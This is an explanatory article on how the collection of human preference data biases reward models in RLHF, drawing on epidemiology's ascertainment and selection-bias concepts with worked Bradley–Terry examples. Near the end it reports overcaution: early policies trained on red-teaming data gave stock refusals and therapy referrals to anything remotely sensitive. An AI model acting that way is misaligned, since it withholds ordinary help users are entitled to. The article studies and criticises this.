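# How the process of collecting human feedback shapes what reward models learn

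## Reward models, preference data and the idea of ascertainment

A reward model is a neural network that scores the answers of a language model. A language model in training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers ask people to judge a sample, fit a reward model to those judgements and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The judgements are usually comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the answer that a person preferred.

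Any set of comparisons is a small, non-random sample of the judgements that people could make. Developers pick the prompts, a model generates the answers, a contractor recruits the people who judge them, and someone discards the records that look bad. Each step can bias the data towards one kind of answer, and a reward model trained on biased data may then reward features, such as length or a confident tone, that people do not value for their own sake. Epidemiologists use the term "ascertainment" for the process by which cases are noticed and recorded. Few papers on preference data use the term, and no established school applies it to reward models, but it is a convenient way to organise scattered evidence.

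### How comparisons become a reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

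The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. Getting from comparisons to numbers requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

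P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards. One of Lambert's example prompts is a question about how to sleep better. One answer is a single plain sentence, and the other is long, with headings and bullet points. Suppose a reward model gives the long answer 2.5 and the short one 1.5. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the long answer is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 0 would mean 50%, and a gap of 2 would mean 88%. A score of 2.5 means nothing on its own because only differences enter the formula, so scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%.

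To fit the model, developers minimise a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

The loss is 0.31 if the person picked the long answer about sleep, and 1.31 if they picked the short one, which the model had given only a 27% chance. The correction to the scores is also larger in the second case. If 100 people compare this pair and 73 choose the long answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals log(73/27), which is 0.99. The fitted gap therefore reproduces the split among the recorded labels. Judgements that nobody recorded do not enter the loss, so a selective record can change the fitted reward.

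Most pairs appear in the data only once or a few times, so the network has to generalise from features that many pairs share. If long answers win most of the recorded comparisons, the network can lower its loss by giving long answers higher scores. It will do so whether people wanted the length itself or something else that came with it.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now have cheaper sources of training signal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Where no automatic check exists, another language model can compare answers or grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs roughly $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a judgement by an AI model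 costs less than a cent.

Developers still use human comparisons. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but does not say there how much their preferences weigh in training. According to Lambert, NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences and AI feedback. Lambert also cites research in which the best arrangement was to send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge.

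Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic bias. "Little bias" can only be relative, because *Preference Data*, the book's chapter on collection, describes several systematic tendencies in human labels, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that agree with the user. AI feedback still has the problem of collection, since someone has to choose the prompts and answers that the AI judge will see.

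Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its complete human preference data together with the methods used to collect it; the largest recent public sets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Most of the evidence therefore concerns research datasets, and commercial pipelines may behave differently.

### Ascertainment bias in medicine

*Ascertainment bias*, an entry in the online reference Catalog of Bias, defines the term as a distortion that arises when the way data are collected makes some members of the target population more likely than others to appear in the results. Thyroid cancer in South Korea is a clear example. In 2012, the country recorded 148.3 new cases per 100,000 people among the richest fifth of adults and 84.8 among the poorest fifth, figures that, taken alone, make wealth look like a risk factor.

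In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared thyroid cancer incidence with screening and mortality. About 24% of the richest fifth reported a thyroid screening in the two years to mid-2012, against 11.5% of the poorest fifth. Between 2011 and 2015, thyroid cancer killed 0.7 per 100,000 a year among the richest and 1.0 among the poorest. As a control, they looked at lung cancer and stroke, which screening is less likely to overdiagnose, and found that higher income went with both lower incidence and lower mortality.

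The trend over time fits the same explanation. Recorded incidence in the whole population rose from 46.6 per 100,000 in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 by 2015 as concern about needless diagnosis grew. From 2012 to 2015, the rate halved in the richest fifth and fell by about 40% in the poorest. Mortality stayed near 1 per 100,000 throughout, even when recorded incidence doubled, which suggests that most of the extra cancers were never going to kill anyone. This weakens the argument that the rich died less often because screening saved them.

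*Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) explains that many thyroid cancers are small and harmless. The number that doctors find therefore depends on how hard they look. Each of the Korean diagnoses may have been correct, but it would be a mistake to read a difference in diagnoses between two groups as a difference in risk when their members had unequal chances of being diagnosed. The Korean case is an example of selection bias, the wider term for any difference between the recorded data and the target population that comes from how records entered the data.

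Information bias is an error in the record itself, for instance when a pathologist misreads a slide. Such errors are most likely to create a false difference between groups when they are more common in one group than in the other. Errors that are equally common in both usually, though not always, blur a real difference. Confounding occurs when another factor, called a confounder, influences both of the things a researcher is trying to relate. If, hypothetically, well-paid Koreans had more exposure to radiation that causes thyroid cancer, income would be associated with cancer across the whole population even if doctors examined every adult and never made an error. Screening everyone removes the ascertainment bias and better laboratories remove the information bias, but dealing with the confounding would require comparing rich and poor people with similar exposure.

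Epidemiologists do not use these terms consistently. Catalog of Bias counts it as ascertainment bias when clinical trial staff know who received the treatment and this affects how they assess outcomes, but others would call this information bias. *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions* classes closer medical follow-up of one group as information bias, although the mechanism is much the same as in Korea. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* (2026) treats surveillance bias and ascertainment bias as the same thing. Its example is a study in which vaccinated children saw a doctor about seven times a year and unvaccinated children about twice, so eczema or mild asthma was much less likely to be diagnosed in the unvaccinated group. *Evaluating the Ascertainment Bias of SARS-CoV-2 Using Spatial Backcalculation of Airport Screening* (2026) uses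 "ascertainment bias" for the gap between documented and actual infections, which requires no comparison of groups. For preference data, it is simplest to use "ascertainment" for the process of noticing and recording, "selection bias" for the distortion this process can cause, and "information bias" for errors in the label.

### When one test decides who gets the next

Verification bias arises when the result of a preliminary test determines who receives the definitive one. The usual example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

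In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 men have cancer, and the blood test is positive for 40 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy men. The test's sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is 40%. Its specificity, the share of healthy men it clears, is 90%. All 130 men with a positive result have a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others do. The biopsies find the 40 cancers that the test caught but only 6 of the 60 it missed, so sensitivity among the men with biopsies is 40/46, or 87%. The healthy men who have biopsies are all 90 with positive results but only 81 of the 810 with negative results, so specificity is 81/171, or 47%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity as the general pattern when researchers leave unverified patients out of the calculation, and gives "ascertainment bias" as another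 name for it.

Statisticians can try to estimate the missing results. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes an attempt by Rinaa Punglia and colleagues, who had data on 6,691 men in a screening study, about 11% of whom had a biopsy. They modelled how age, PSA, family history and other factors predicted cancer among the men with biopsies, then used the model to estimate how many of the other men had cancer. They estimated that the customary PSA threshold missed up to 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men. The calculation depends on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced both the decision to do a biopsy and the presence of cancer, and they acknowledged that such factors might exist.

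Preference data can have the same structure. When an AI judge labels the easy comparisons and passes the difficult ones to people, its verdict corresponds to the blood test and the human label to the biopsy. If a developer measured the judge's accuracy only on the comparisons that people saw, the figure would probably be too low for the rest, since people saw the hard cases. The developer would also never discover the comparisons on which the judge was confident and wrong.

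### From a possible judgement to a training record

Carrying the vocabulary over requires a decision about what corresponds to what.

| | Thyroid cancer in Korea | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All Korean adults | The prompts, answers and people whose preferences the reward model is meant to represent |
| Case | One person's cancer | One person's judgement between two answers |
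| Screening | Examinations, more common among the well-off | Whatever determines that this person judges this pair |
| Record | A diagnosis in the insurance database | A comparison in the training set |
| Apparent rate | Diagnoses per 100,000 people | Share of comparisons won by, for example, the longer answer |

A judgement reaches the training set in six stages: prompt, answers, rater, judgement, recording and filtering. The question about sleep, for example, first has to get into the pool of prompts, either because a user typed it or because somebody wrote it for the purpose. This pool determines which topics the data cover. A model then generates the answers. Developers generally prefer answers from the model they are about to train, or from a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Practitioners call such data on-policy. If both answers are long bulleted lists,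 the rater cannot show a preference for a short one.

The rater may be an employee of a data vendor, a crowd worker or an ordinary user of a chatbot. Paid raters work from instructions, often very detailed, that the developer and the vendor have agreed on. The rating interface and scale also vary. Lambert describes a common five-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no option for a tie.

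A reward model learns only from the judgements that developers record and keep. A user who sees two answers side by side can ignore the question of which is better, and in a long conversation developers normally collect a preference only on the final turn. Even when a rater gives a graded verdict, developers often reduce it to a plain choice before training, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale. The last step is filtering. A vendor's contract might run for six weeks with a delivery each week, and Lambert expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality.

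Selection bias can enter at any stage that affects whether a judgement ends up in the data, while information bias arises mainly when raters judge answers and when their verdicts are converted into labels. Confounding is not limited to one stage. For example, programmers might send more coding questions than other users and also prefer terser answers. A reward model fitted to pooled data could then learn to favour terse answers to coding questions, when the preference came from the people asking rather than the type of question. To distinguish the two, a developer would need to know who the raters were, which a record containing only a prompt, two answers and a label does not show.

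### Where the analogy is weak

A thyroid tumour is present or absent before anyone examines the patient, and a tissue sample can usually show which. A rater's preference between two answers about sleep may not exist until someone asks for it, and some raters might choose differently the next day. In such cases, there is no true value behind the label for a better test to uncover. Lambert regards complete and accurate modelling of human preferences as impossible. Selection bias is still meaningful if the developer defines the target as the judgements that specified people would make in specified circumstances, such as with time to read both answers and a means of checking the facts. But choosing those people and circumstances is partly a decision about whose judgement ought to count, which the developer cannot settle by collecting more data.

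The concept of information bias applies less well to preference data, because without a true value it is hard to distinguish an error from a disagreement. A reader in a hurry may prefer the one-sentence answer and an insomniac the long one, and neither is mistaken. But if one of the answers recommended coffee at bedtime, a rater who chose it for its friendly tone would have missed something most people care about. The medical model fits best when part of an answer's quality can be checked, and worst when the choice is purely a matter of taste.

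A label is also relative, unlike a diagnosis. It records one person's view that the chosen answer is better than the particular alternative on the screen, and Lambert points out that both can be wrong. Developers also create the candidate answers by sampling them from a model, whereas Korean adults existed before anyone screened them. Training changes how the model writes, so the population of answers changes from one round of collection to the next.

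The problem in Korea came to light because a second measure, mortality, did not depend on how many people had been screened. Preference data seldom come with a comparable independent measure. The nearest substitutes are tasks with answers that a computer can verify, and counterfactual pairs, in which researchers alter one feature of an answer and check whether its score changes. Both cover only part of what people want from an answer.

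Developers of reward models, however, can check what their usual process misses more easily than epidemiologists can, because doctors cannot take biopsies from thousands of apparently healthy men just to find out which cancers the blood test fails to detect. Developers can draw prompts at random, assign pairs to raters at random, and pay a few dollars each for human labels on a random sample of the comparisons that the usual process would have skipped.

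## When selection changes the fitted reward and when it does not

Leaving most judgements out of a dataset often does no harm. Selection changes the fitted reward when, for a given prompt and pair of answers, a judgement favouring one answer is more likely to enter the data than a judgement favouring the other. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the effect.

### The selection ratio

Let z stand for a prompt and two answers, A and B. Let L be 1 if a person would prefer A and 0 if the person would prefer B, and let S be 1 if that judgement enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. A reward model should estimate P(L=1 | z), the chance that someone in the target population prefers A. Its training data show only P(L=1 | z, S=1), the chance among recorded judgements. By Bayes' rule,

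P(L=1 | z, S=1) = P(S=1 | L=1, z) × P(L=1 | z) / P(S=1 | z),

and the same equation holds with L=0 in place of L=1. Dividing one by the other cancels P(S=1 | z), and taking logarithms gives

logit P(L=1 | z, S=1) = logit P(L=1 | z) + log [P(S=1 | L=1, z) / P(S=1 | L=0, z)],

where logit p means the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The fraction in the last term is the selection ratio. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same equation for statisticians who deliberately subsample a large dataset, and they call the last term the log-selection bias.

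Suppose people are evenly split between the long and the short answer about sleep, and a chatbot asks its users which they prefer. If 3% of those who prefer the long answer respond and 2% of those who prefer the short one do, the selection ratio is 1.5. The long answer then wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and its log-odds of winning rise from 0 to log 1.5, or 0.41. It would also win 60% if the response rates were 30% and 20%, because the overall response rate cancels out of the equation.

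Training on these comparisons gives a reward model no means of separating the two terms on the right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true log-odds are r(A) − r(B). Suppose that the log of the selection ratio also splits into a score for each answer, b(A) − b(B). The recorded log-odds are then

[r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)],

which is another Bradley–Terry model with r + b in place of r. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data will learn r + b, and it will fit the recorded comparisons as well as any model could. Held-out comparisons from the same source would not expose the error, since they contain the same b. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the corresponding result for raters' default tendencies, such as a liking for familiar formats. If the tendency takes the form b(A) − b(B), the fitted reward includes it.

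### A worked example with thumbs ratings

In an invented example, a chatbot gives warm answers to some users and plain answers to others. Each kind satisfies 70% of users, but people differ in how readily they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

| | Warm answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Chance that a satisfied user rates | 2% | 1% |
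| Chance that a dissatisfied user rates | 1% | 2% |
| Thumbs up | 140 | 70 |
| Thumbs down | 30 | 60 |
| Recorded approval | 82% | 54% |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, but the equation still applies if L means satisfaction and z means a prompt with one answer. The true log-odds of satisfaction are 0.85 for both warm and plain answers. The selection ratio is 2 for warm answers and 1/2 for plain ones, so the recorded log-odds are 0.85 + 0.69 = 1.54 and 0.85 − 0.69 = 0.15 (after rounding). These differ by log 4, or 1.39, even though the answers are equal in quality. If a developer used the recorded log-odds as rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that 80% of people prefer the warm answer. The developer would see little sign of the problem in the overall response rates, which are 1.7% for warm answers and 1.3% for plain ones.

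Other uneven response patterns would create no gap between warm and plain answers. If users were ten times as likely to rate warm answers as plain ones, whether or not they were satisfied, recorded approval would be 70% for both. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, whatever the style, recorded approval would be 82% for both. That figure is too high, but only the difference between answers matters for a reward model, and that difference would be correct.

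Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, reach the same conclusion for health surveys. In their logistic model of who takes part, the estimated odds ratio between a characteristic and an outcome is biased only when both affect participation. Even then, the bias disappears if the two effects multiply. For example, if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate and warm answers tripled everyone's chance of rating, the selection ratio would be 2 for both styles.

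### When selection depends only on the prompt and the answers

Data are "missing at random" if, given the other information in the record, the chance of recording a value does not depend on the value itself. If it still does, the data are "missing not at random." The name "missing at random" is misleading because selection can be extremely uneven and still meet this definition. Comparisons are missing at random when P(S=1 | L, z) = P(S=1 | z), which makes the selection ratio 1 and its logarithm 0.

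Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* when they rank language models from comparisons. A developer can also satisfy it by design. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) describes using items' features and AI models' predictions, all available before anyone gives a label, to choose which items people should label. The thumbs ratings are missing not at random, because satisfaction affects whether a user rates. Records of which answers users copy are also missing not at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a user may like an answer without copying it.

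The invented PSA example shows why selection on z alone can be harmless. Among men with a negative blood test, 6.9% had cancer, both in the 87 who had a biopsy (6 cases) and in all 870 (60 cases). Selective biopsies distorted the estimate of the test's sensitivity but not the estimate of the chance of cancer given the test result. A reward model also estimates a conditional probability, the chance of a verdict given the prompt and answers.

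Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a model with the lowest possible loss recovers the correct preference probabilities on the pairs that people compared, provided that some set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce the recorded preferences and the model can express those rewards. When the selection ratio is 1, these probabilities are also the preferences of the target population. The proof covers only pairs with some chance of appearing in the data. If an AI judge passes only difficult comparisons to people, the human labels are missing at random, but the labels collected don't constrain the rewards for comparisons that the judge does not pass on.

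Overlap can also fail within the pairs that people do see. Suppose that the more accurate answer in every recorded pair is also the longer one, and that it wins 73% of the time. A reward of 1 for accuracy and 0 for length fits perfectly, and so does a reward of 0 for accuracy and 1 for length, or any other split that adds up to 1. But if a short, accurate answer is compared with a long, inaccurate one, rewarding accuracy alone predicts that the accurate answer will win 73% of the time, while rewarding length alone predicts 27%. The recorded comparisons don't determine which of these rewards the model learns, so that depends on something else, such as which feature the network detects more easily.

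Features seldom always go together in real data, and overlap is usually a matter of degree. Pukdee and colleagues measure it with a quantity called connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on all the recorded pairs and still differ widely on the pairs a developer cares about. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions, using labels from another reward model. The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test data and produced accuracies of 74% and 75%. The dataset with the highest connectivity reached 78%. Training data from the same collection as the test data reached 82%. It had lower connectivity than the 78% dataset but larger gaps between the scores of paired answers.

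### When the model leaves something out

Even if a developer selects records without regard to the verdict, the fitted reward can be biased when selection depends on something that also affects preferences and the model has no data on it. Suppose half of the target population are programmers, 73% of programmers prefer the terser of two answers, and 73% of everyone else prefer the fuller one. Overall opinion is evenly split, but if programmers supply 80% of the comparisons, the terse answer wins 64% of them. The selection ratio is about 1.8, meaning that a verdict for the terse answer is about 1.8 times as likely to enter the data as a verdict for the fuller one. The labels are missing not at random if the record omits each rater's occupation. If it included occupation, they would be missing at random, and the developer could model the two groups separately and recombine them in their true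 proportions.

A model may also combine its variables too simply. Fithian and Hastie imagine a rare disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk for the tenth of the population with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A regression that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone estimates that it multiplies the odds of disease by 4.0 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. With the right model, selecting on the disease alone would not have distorted the estimated effect. Here it reversed the estimate because it gave more weight to people without a family history.

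The Bradley–Terry assumption can be too simple. One score per answer can reproduce people's preferences only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best of three answers and C the worst. People prefer A to B and A to C 52.5% of the time each, and B to C 62% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. The majorities differ in size because raters notice some differences in quality more readily than others. The log-odds are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and no three scores can reproduce them. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives B about 0.33, A 0.27 and C 0, which wrongly ranks B first. With three times as many comparisons of A and B as of each of the other pairs, A would come first.

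Pukdee and colleagues prove in general that training finds the closest available Bradley–Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears. The choice of pairs can therefore change the reward even when verdicts don't affect which comparisons enter the data.

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent was 4.2% of the total, measured as a weighted sum of squares. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), although it weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. Single scores therefore fit the votes closely but not perfectly. This close fit is little evidence that selection left the scores unbiased, because a bias of the form b(A) − b(B) would create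 no loops.

### Colliders and the size of the bias

A collider is a variable that two others influence. Selecting on it can make those two variables associated even if they are independent in the population. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses gum disease as an example. Poor cleaning and a faulty immune response can both cause it, so a patient who has the disease despite clean teeth probably has the immune problem. The two causes are therefore associated among patients with gum disease.

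The same can happen when a developer discards bad answers. A developer might start with four equally common kinds of answer: accurate and fluent, accurate but clumsy, inaccurate but fluent, and inaccurate and clumsy. Accuracy and fluency are uncorrelated at this point, because half of the fluent answers and half of the clumsy ones are accurate. If the developer discards the answers that are both inaccurate and clumsy, all the remaining clumsy answers are accurate but only half of the fluent ones are, so the correlation between accuracy and fluency becomes −0.5.

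The effect of selection on the fitted reward depends on what the reward model can detect. Suppose that raters care only about accuracy and choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 73% of the time. A model that can detect accuracy can reward it and ignore fluency. If the model can detect only fluency, it will penalise fluency, which the raters don't care about, because clumsy answers beat fluent ones in about 62% of comparisons between the two.

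The thumbs example also involves a collider, because warmth and satisfaction jointly affect whether a user rates. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines selection bias in causal research as collider bias that arises when the exposure and the outcome, or variables related to them, affect who is in the sample. *Collider scope* applies the idea to volunteers in medical studies but notes an exception for logistic regression, where the odds ratio may remain unbiased even when the outcome drives selection. In the thumbs example, this exception corresponds to satisfied users rating more often regardless of style.

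Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Collider stratification bias II* that collider bias is often small but can reverse the expected effect, so finding a collider does not show how important the bias is. Among babies with a low birth weight, for example, a mother's smoking can appear to protect against death. The bias can be as large as ordinary confounding when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect the collider. It is weaker when they are linked to the collider only through other variables. In the common arrangement with the weakest bias, separate causes of the exposure and of the outcome both affect the collider. The bias is then typically under 5%, though it can reach 10–25% if the causes interact or are very common.

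Banack and colleagues also describe a way to calculate an upper limit. Suppose that a feature affects selection directly, and that an unmeasured factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by up to x and the chance of selection by up to y. If x and y are the same with and without the feature, the bias can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

[xy / (x + y − 1)]².

The limit is 5.2 when x and y are both 4, and 1.06 when they are both 1.2, so weak influences can do little damage.

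Chung and Lin describe a real case in which the bias was modest. In a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 adults, 88% agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records. Smokers' odds of having had a proctoscopy, an examination of the rectum, were 0.69 times those of non-smokers in the full sample and 0.76 times among people who agreed. The people who refused were too few, or too similar to the rest, to change the conclusion.

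Thumbs ratings from 1% or 2% of users leave far more room for bias, but the size of that bias still depends on the selection ratios. If satisfied users were only 10% more likely than dissatisfied ones to rate warm answers, and equally likely to rate plain ones, the false gap would be 0.10 instead of 1.39. The predicted preference for warmth would be 52% instead of 80%.

### Assumptions for predicting a preference

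Developers use a reward model to score answers that no rater has seen, so they need to know what people would choose if the policy wrote differently. This is a causal question, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adapt three standard assumptions of causal inference to it. In their framework, each person has a potential label for every prompt and pair of answers, but the data contain only the label for the pair that person saw.

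Consistency means that the recorded label is the person's potential label for that prompt and pair. This requires a well-defined task, because if a rater's choice would change with the order of the answers on the screen or with the instructions, the same texts have more than one potential label.

No unmeasured confounding means that the texts a person sees are statistically independent of how that person would judge them. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, this assumption fails because medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users would. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this link between what raters see and what they prefer. If the developer knows who the experts are, the assumption only needs to hold separately among experts and among non-experts.

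In its strict form, overlap, or positivity, requires every prompt and pair of answers to have some chance of appearing. No dataset of natural language can meet this condition, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker ones. The first is that a limited set of underlying (latent) features captures everything about the texts that affects the reward. The second is that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing. A model can then predict the verdict on an unseen pair from other pairs with the same features.

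Latent overlap is still hard to satisfy, because complete answers are rarely succinct and answers to professional questions are rarely informal. Separating the effects of strongly correlated features takes a lot of data, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also find in experiments, and no amount is enough if the correlation is perfect. If the developer has to account for differences between raters, each kind of rater needs some chance of seeing each combination of features. Raters who judge only harmlessness, on prompts written to provoke harm, provide no direct evidence of how they would judge ordinary requests for help.

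Under these assumptions, the average label for a combination of features equals the average potential label, and differences in reward follow from the Bradley–Terry formula. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several settings can sometimes compensate when one of them fails.

They also don't cover whether a judgement enters the dataset once someone has made it. In the thumbs example, a developer could decide by coin toss which users receive warm answers. Randomisation would rule out confounding and guarantee overlap, but the recorded gap would still be 1.39, because users decide whether to rate after seeing the answer. The developer also needs the labels to be missing at random.

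### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more data reduces random error around whatever value the collection process produces. In the thumbs example, there is no real gap between the two styles, but with 10,000 answers of each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.86 to 1.91. With a million of each, it runs from 1.33 to 1.44, which would make a developer more confident in the false difference.

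Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a theoretical paper on how raters' working conditions might affect their labels. Independent errors with no overall direction average out, but a shift in one direction remains. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. An even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12, however many labels the developer buys.

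More data also cannot fully correct a model of the wrong form. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that a Bradley–Terry model could represent and others that it could not, and trained on up to 131,072 comparisons of each. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences the model could represent, and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the others. Theory implies that part of the remaining error in the second case would persist with unlimited data.

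Different explanations can produce identical data, so a better method of analysis does not solve the problem by itself. A developer would record 82% approval for warm answers and 54% for plain ones if users liked both equally and responded as in the table. The developer would record the same figures if 82% and 54% of users really were satisfied and all of them were equally likely to rate. Xing proves more generally, for comparisons, that if raters' default tendencies can take any form, any set of rewards is compatible with any set of choice probabilities.

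Igelström and colleagues distinguish between combinations that are possible but happen to be missing from the sample and combinations that can never occur. More data can fix only the first kind of gap in overlap. If the model sometimes writes concise, complete answers, a larger sample will eventually include one, unless the collection process always excludes them.

Otherwise, the developer needs information about the judgements that the usual process leaves out. In the thumbs example, the developer could ask a random sample of the silent users whether they were satisfied. If all of them replied, about 70% would say yes for each style, and the developer could use their replies to reweight the volunteered ratings.

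## Which prompts and answers are put up for comparison

Developers take prompts from the raters themselves, from a list drawn up in advance, or from questions that people have already sent to a product or posted on a forum. The source affects both the range of topics and how much influence raters have. Raters who write their own prompts shape the answers as well as choosing between them, while raters who are given prompts influence only the choice. The answers also limit the feedback, because raters cannot show a preference about a feature that both answers share.

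### Sources of prompts

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, consists of conversations that raters started. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, which developers call red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic then reversed these choices so that its preference model (another name for a reward model) would give lower scores to more harmful answers, as described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming.

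In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) also let raters write the prompts but steered their choice of subject. They asked each of 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people in their community would disagree about. Users of Chatbot Arena also write their own prompts, but nobody recruits them or suggests a topic, so their prompts are probably the closest public equivalent to those a commercial chatbot receives.

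Developers assign prompts when they want several people to judge the same thing. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has 5,323 prompts and four judgements of each comparison, from people with different levels of expertise. Experts and other raters saw the same answers, so differences in what they saw cannot explain their disagreements. Community Alignment, a Meta dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), includes some opening prompts that were given to raters and others that raters wrote themselves. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

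Language models can also write prompts. For red-teaming, *Constitutional AI* (2022) added 140,335 prompts from a model to 42,496 from people.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Raters, who sought help or tried to provoke harm | Successive versions of Anthropic's models |
| PRISM | Raters, with some steering towards values and controversy | Up to four of 21 models, then the top-rated one |
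| Chatbot Arena | Users, on any subject | Two of more than a hundred models |
| MultiPref | The dataset's developers supplied them | Six models, in every combination |
| Community Alignment | Partly the developers, partly the raters | Mostly one model that Meta asked for diverse answers |

A drawback of assigned prompts is that raters have to imagine what would help someone with, for example, trouble sleeping, whereas that person would know. Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences people express in a professional setting carry over to a model's eventual users.

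The mix of prompts can change which answers win. In PRISM, the small open model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because Arena emphasizes practical tasks and coding, although the two datasets also differ in their raters and in what motivated them.

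### Conversations that build on earlier choices

In a conversation, the answer a rater chooses becomes part of the next prompt. Bai and colleagues note that this moved their helpfulness conversations in a beneficial direction and their red-teaming conversations in a harmful one. After the first turn, red-teaming raters were usually continuing from the worse of two replies.

This caused a problem when they trained policies. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. A short refusal was enough to earn a high harmlessness score. They thought a better reply would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but the models had little chance to learn such replies from the red-teaming data. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training,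 and recommended that other developers ask raters to choose the better reply instead of the worse one.

In PRISM, up to four models reply to the opening prompt, but the top-rated model then supplies both answers in every later turn. Kirk and colleagues found that these later answers were more alike in style and content, and that raters gave them closer scores. Comparisons from later turns therefore contain less information about broad differences between answers than those from the first turn.

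### When raters judge answers to their own prompts
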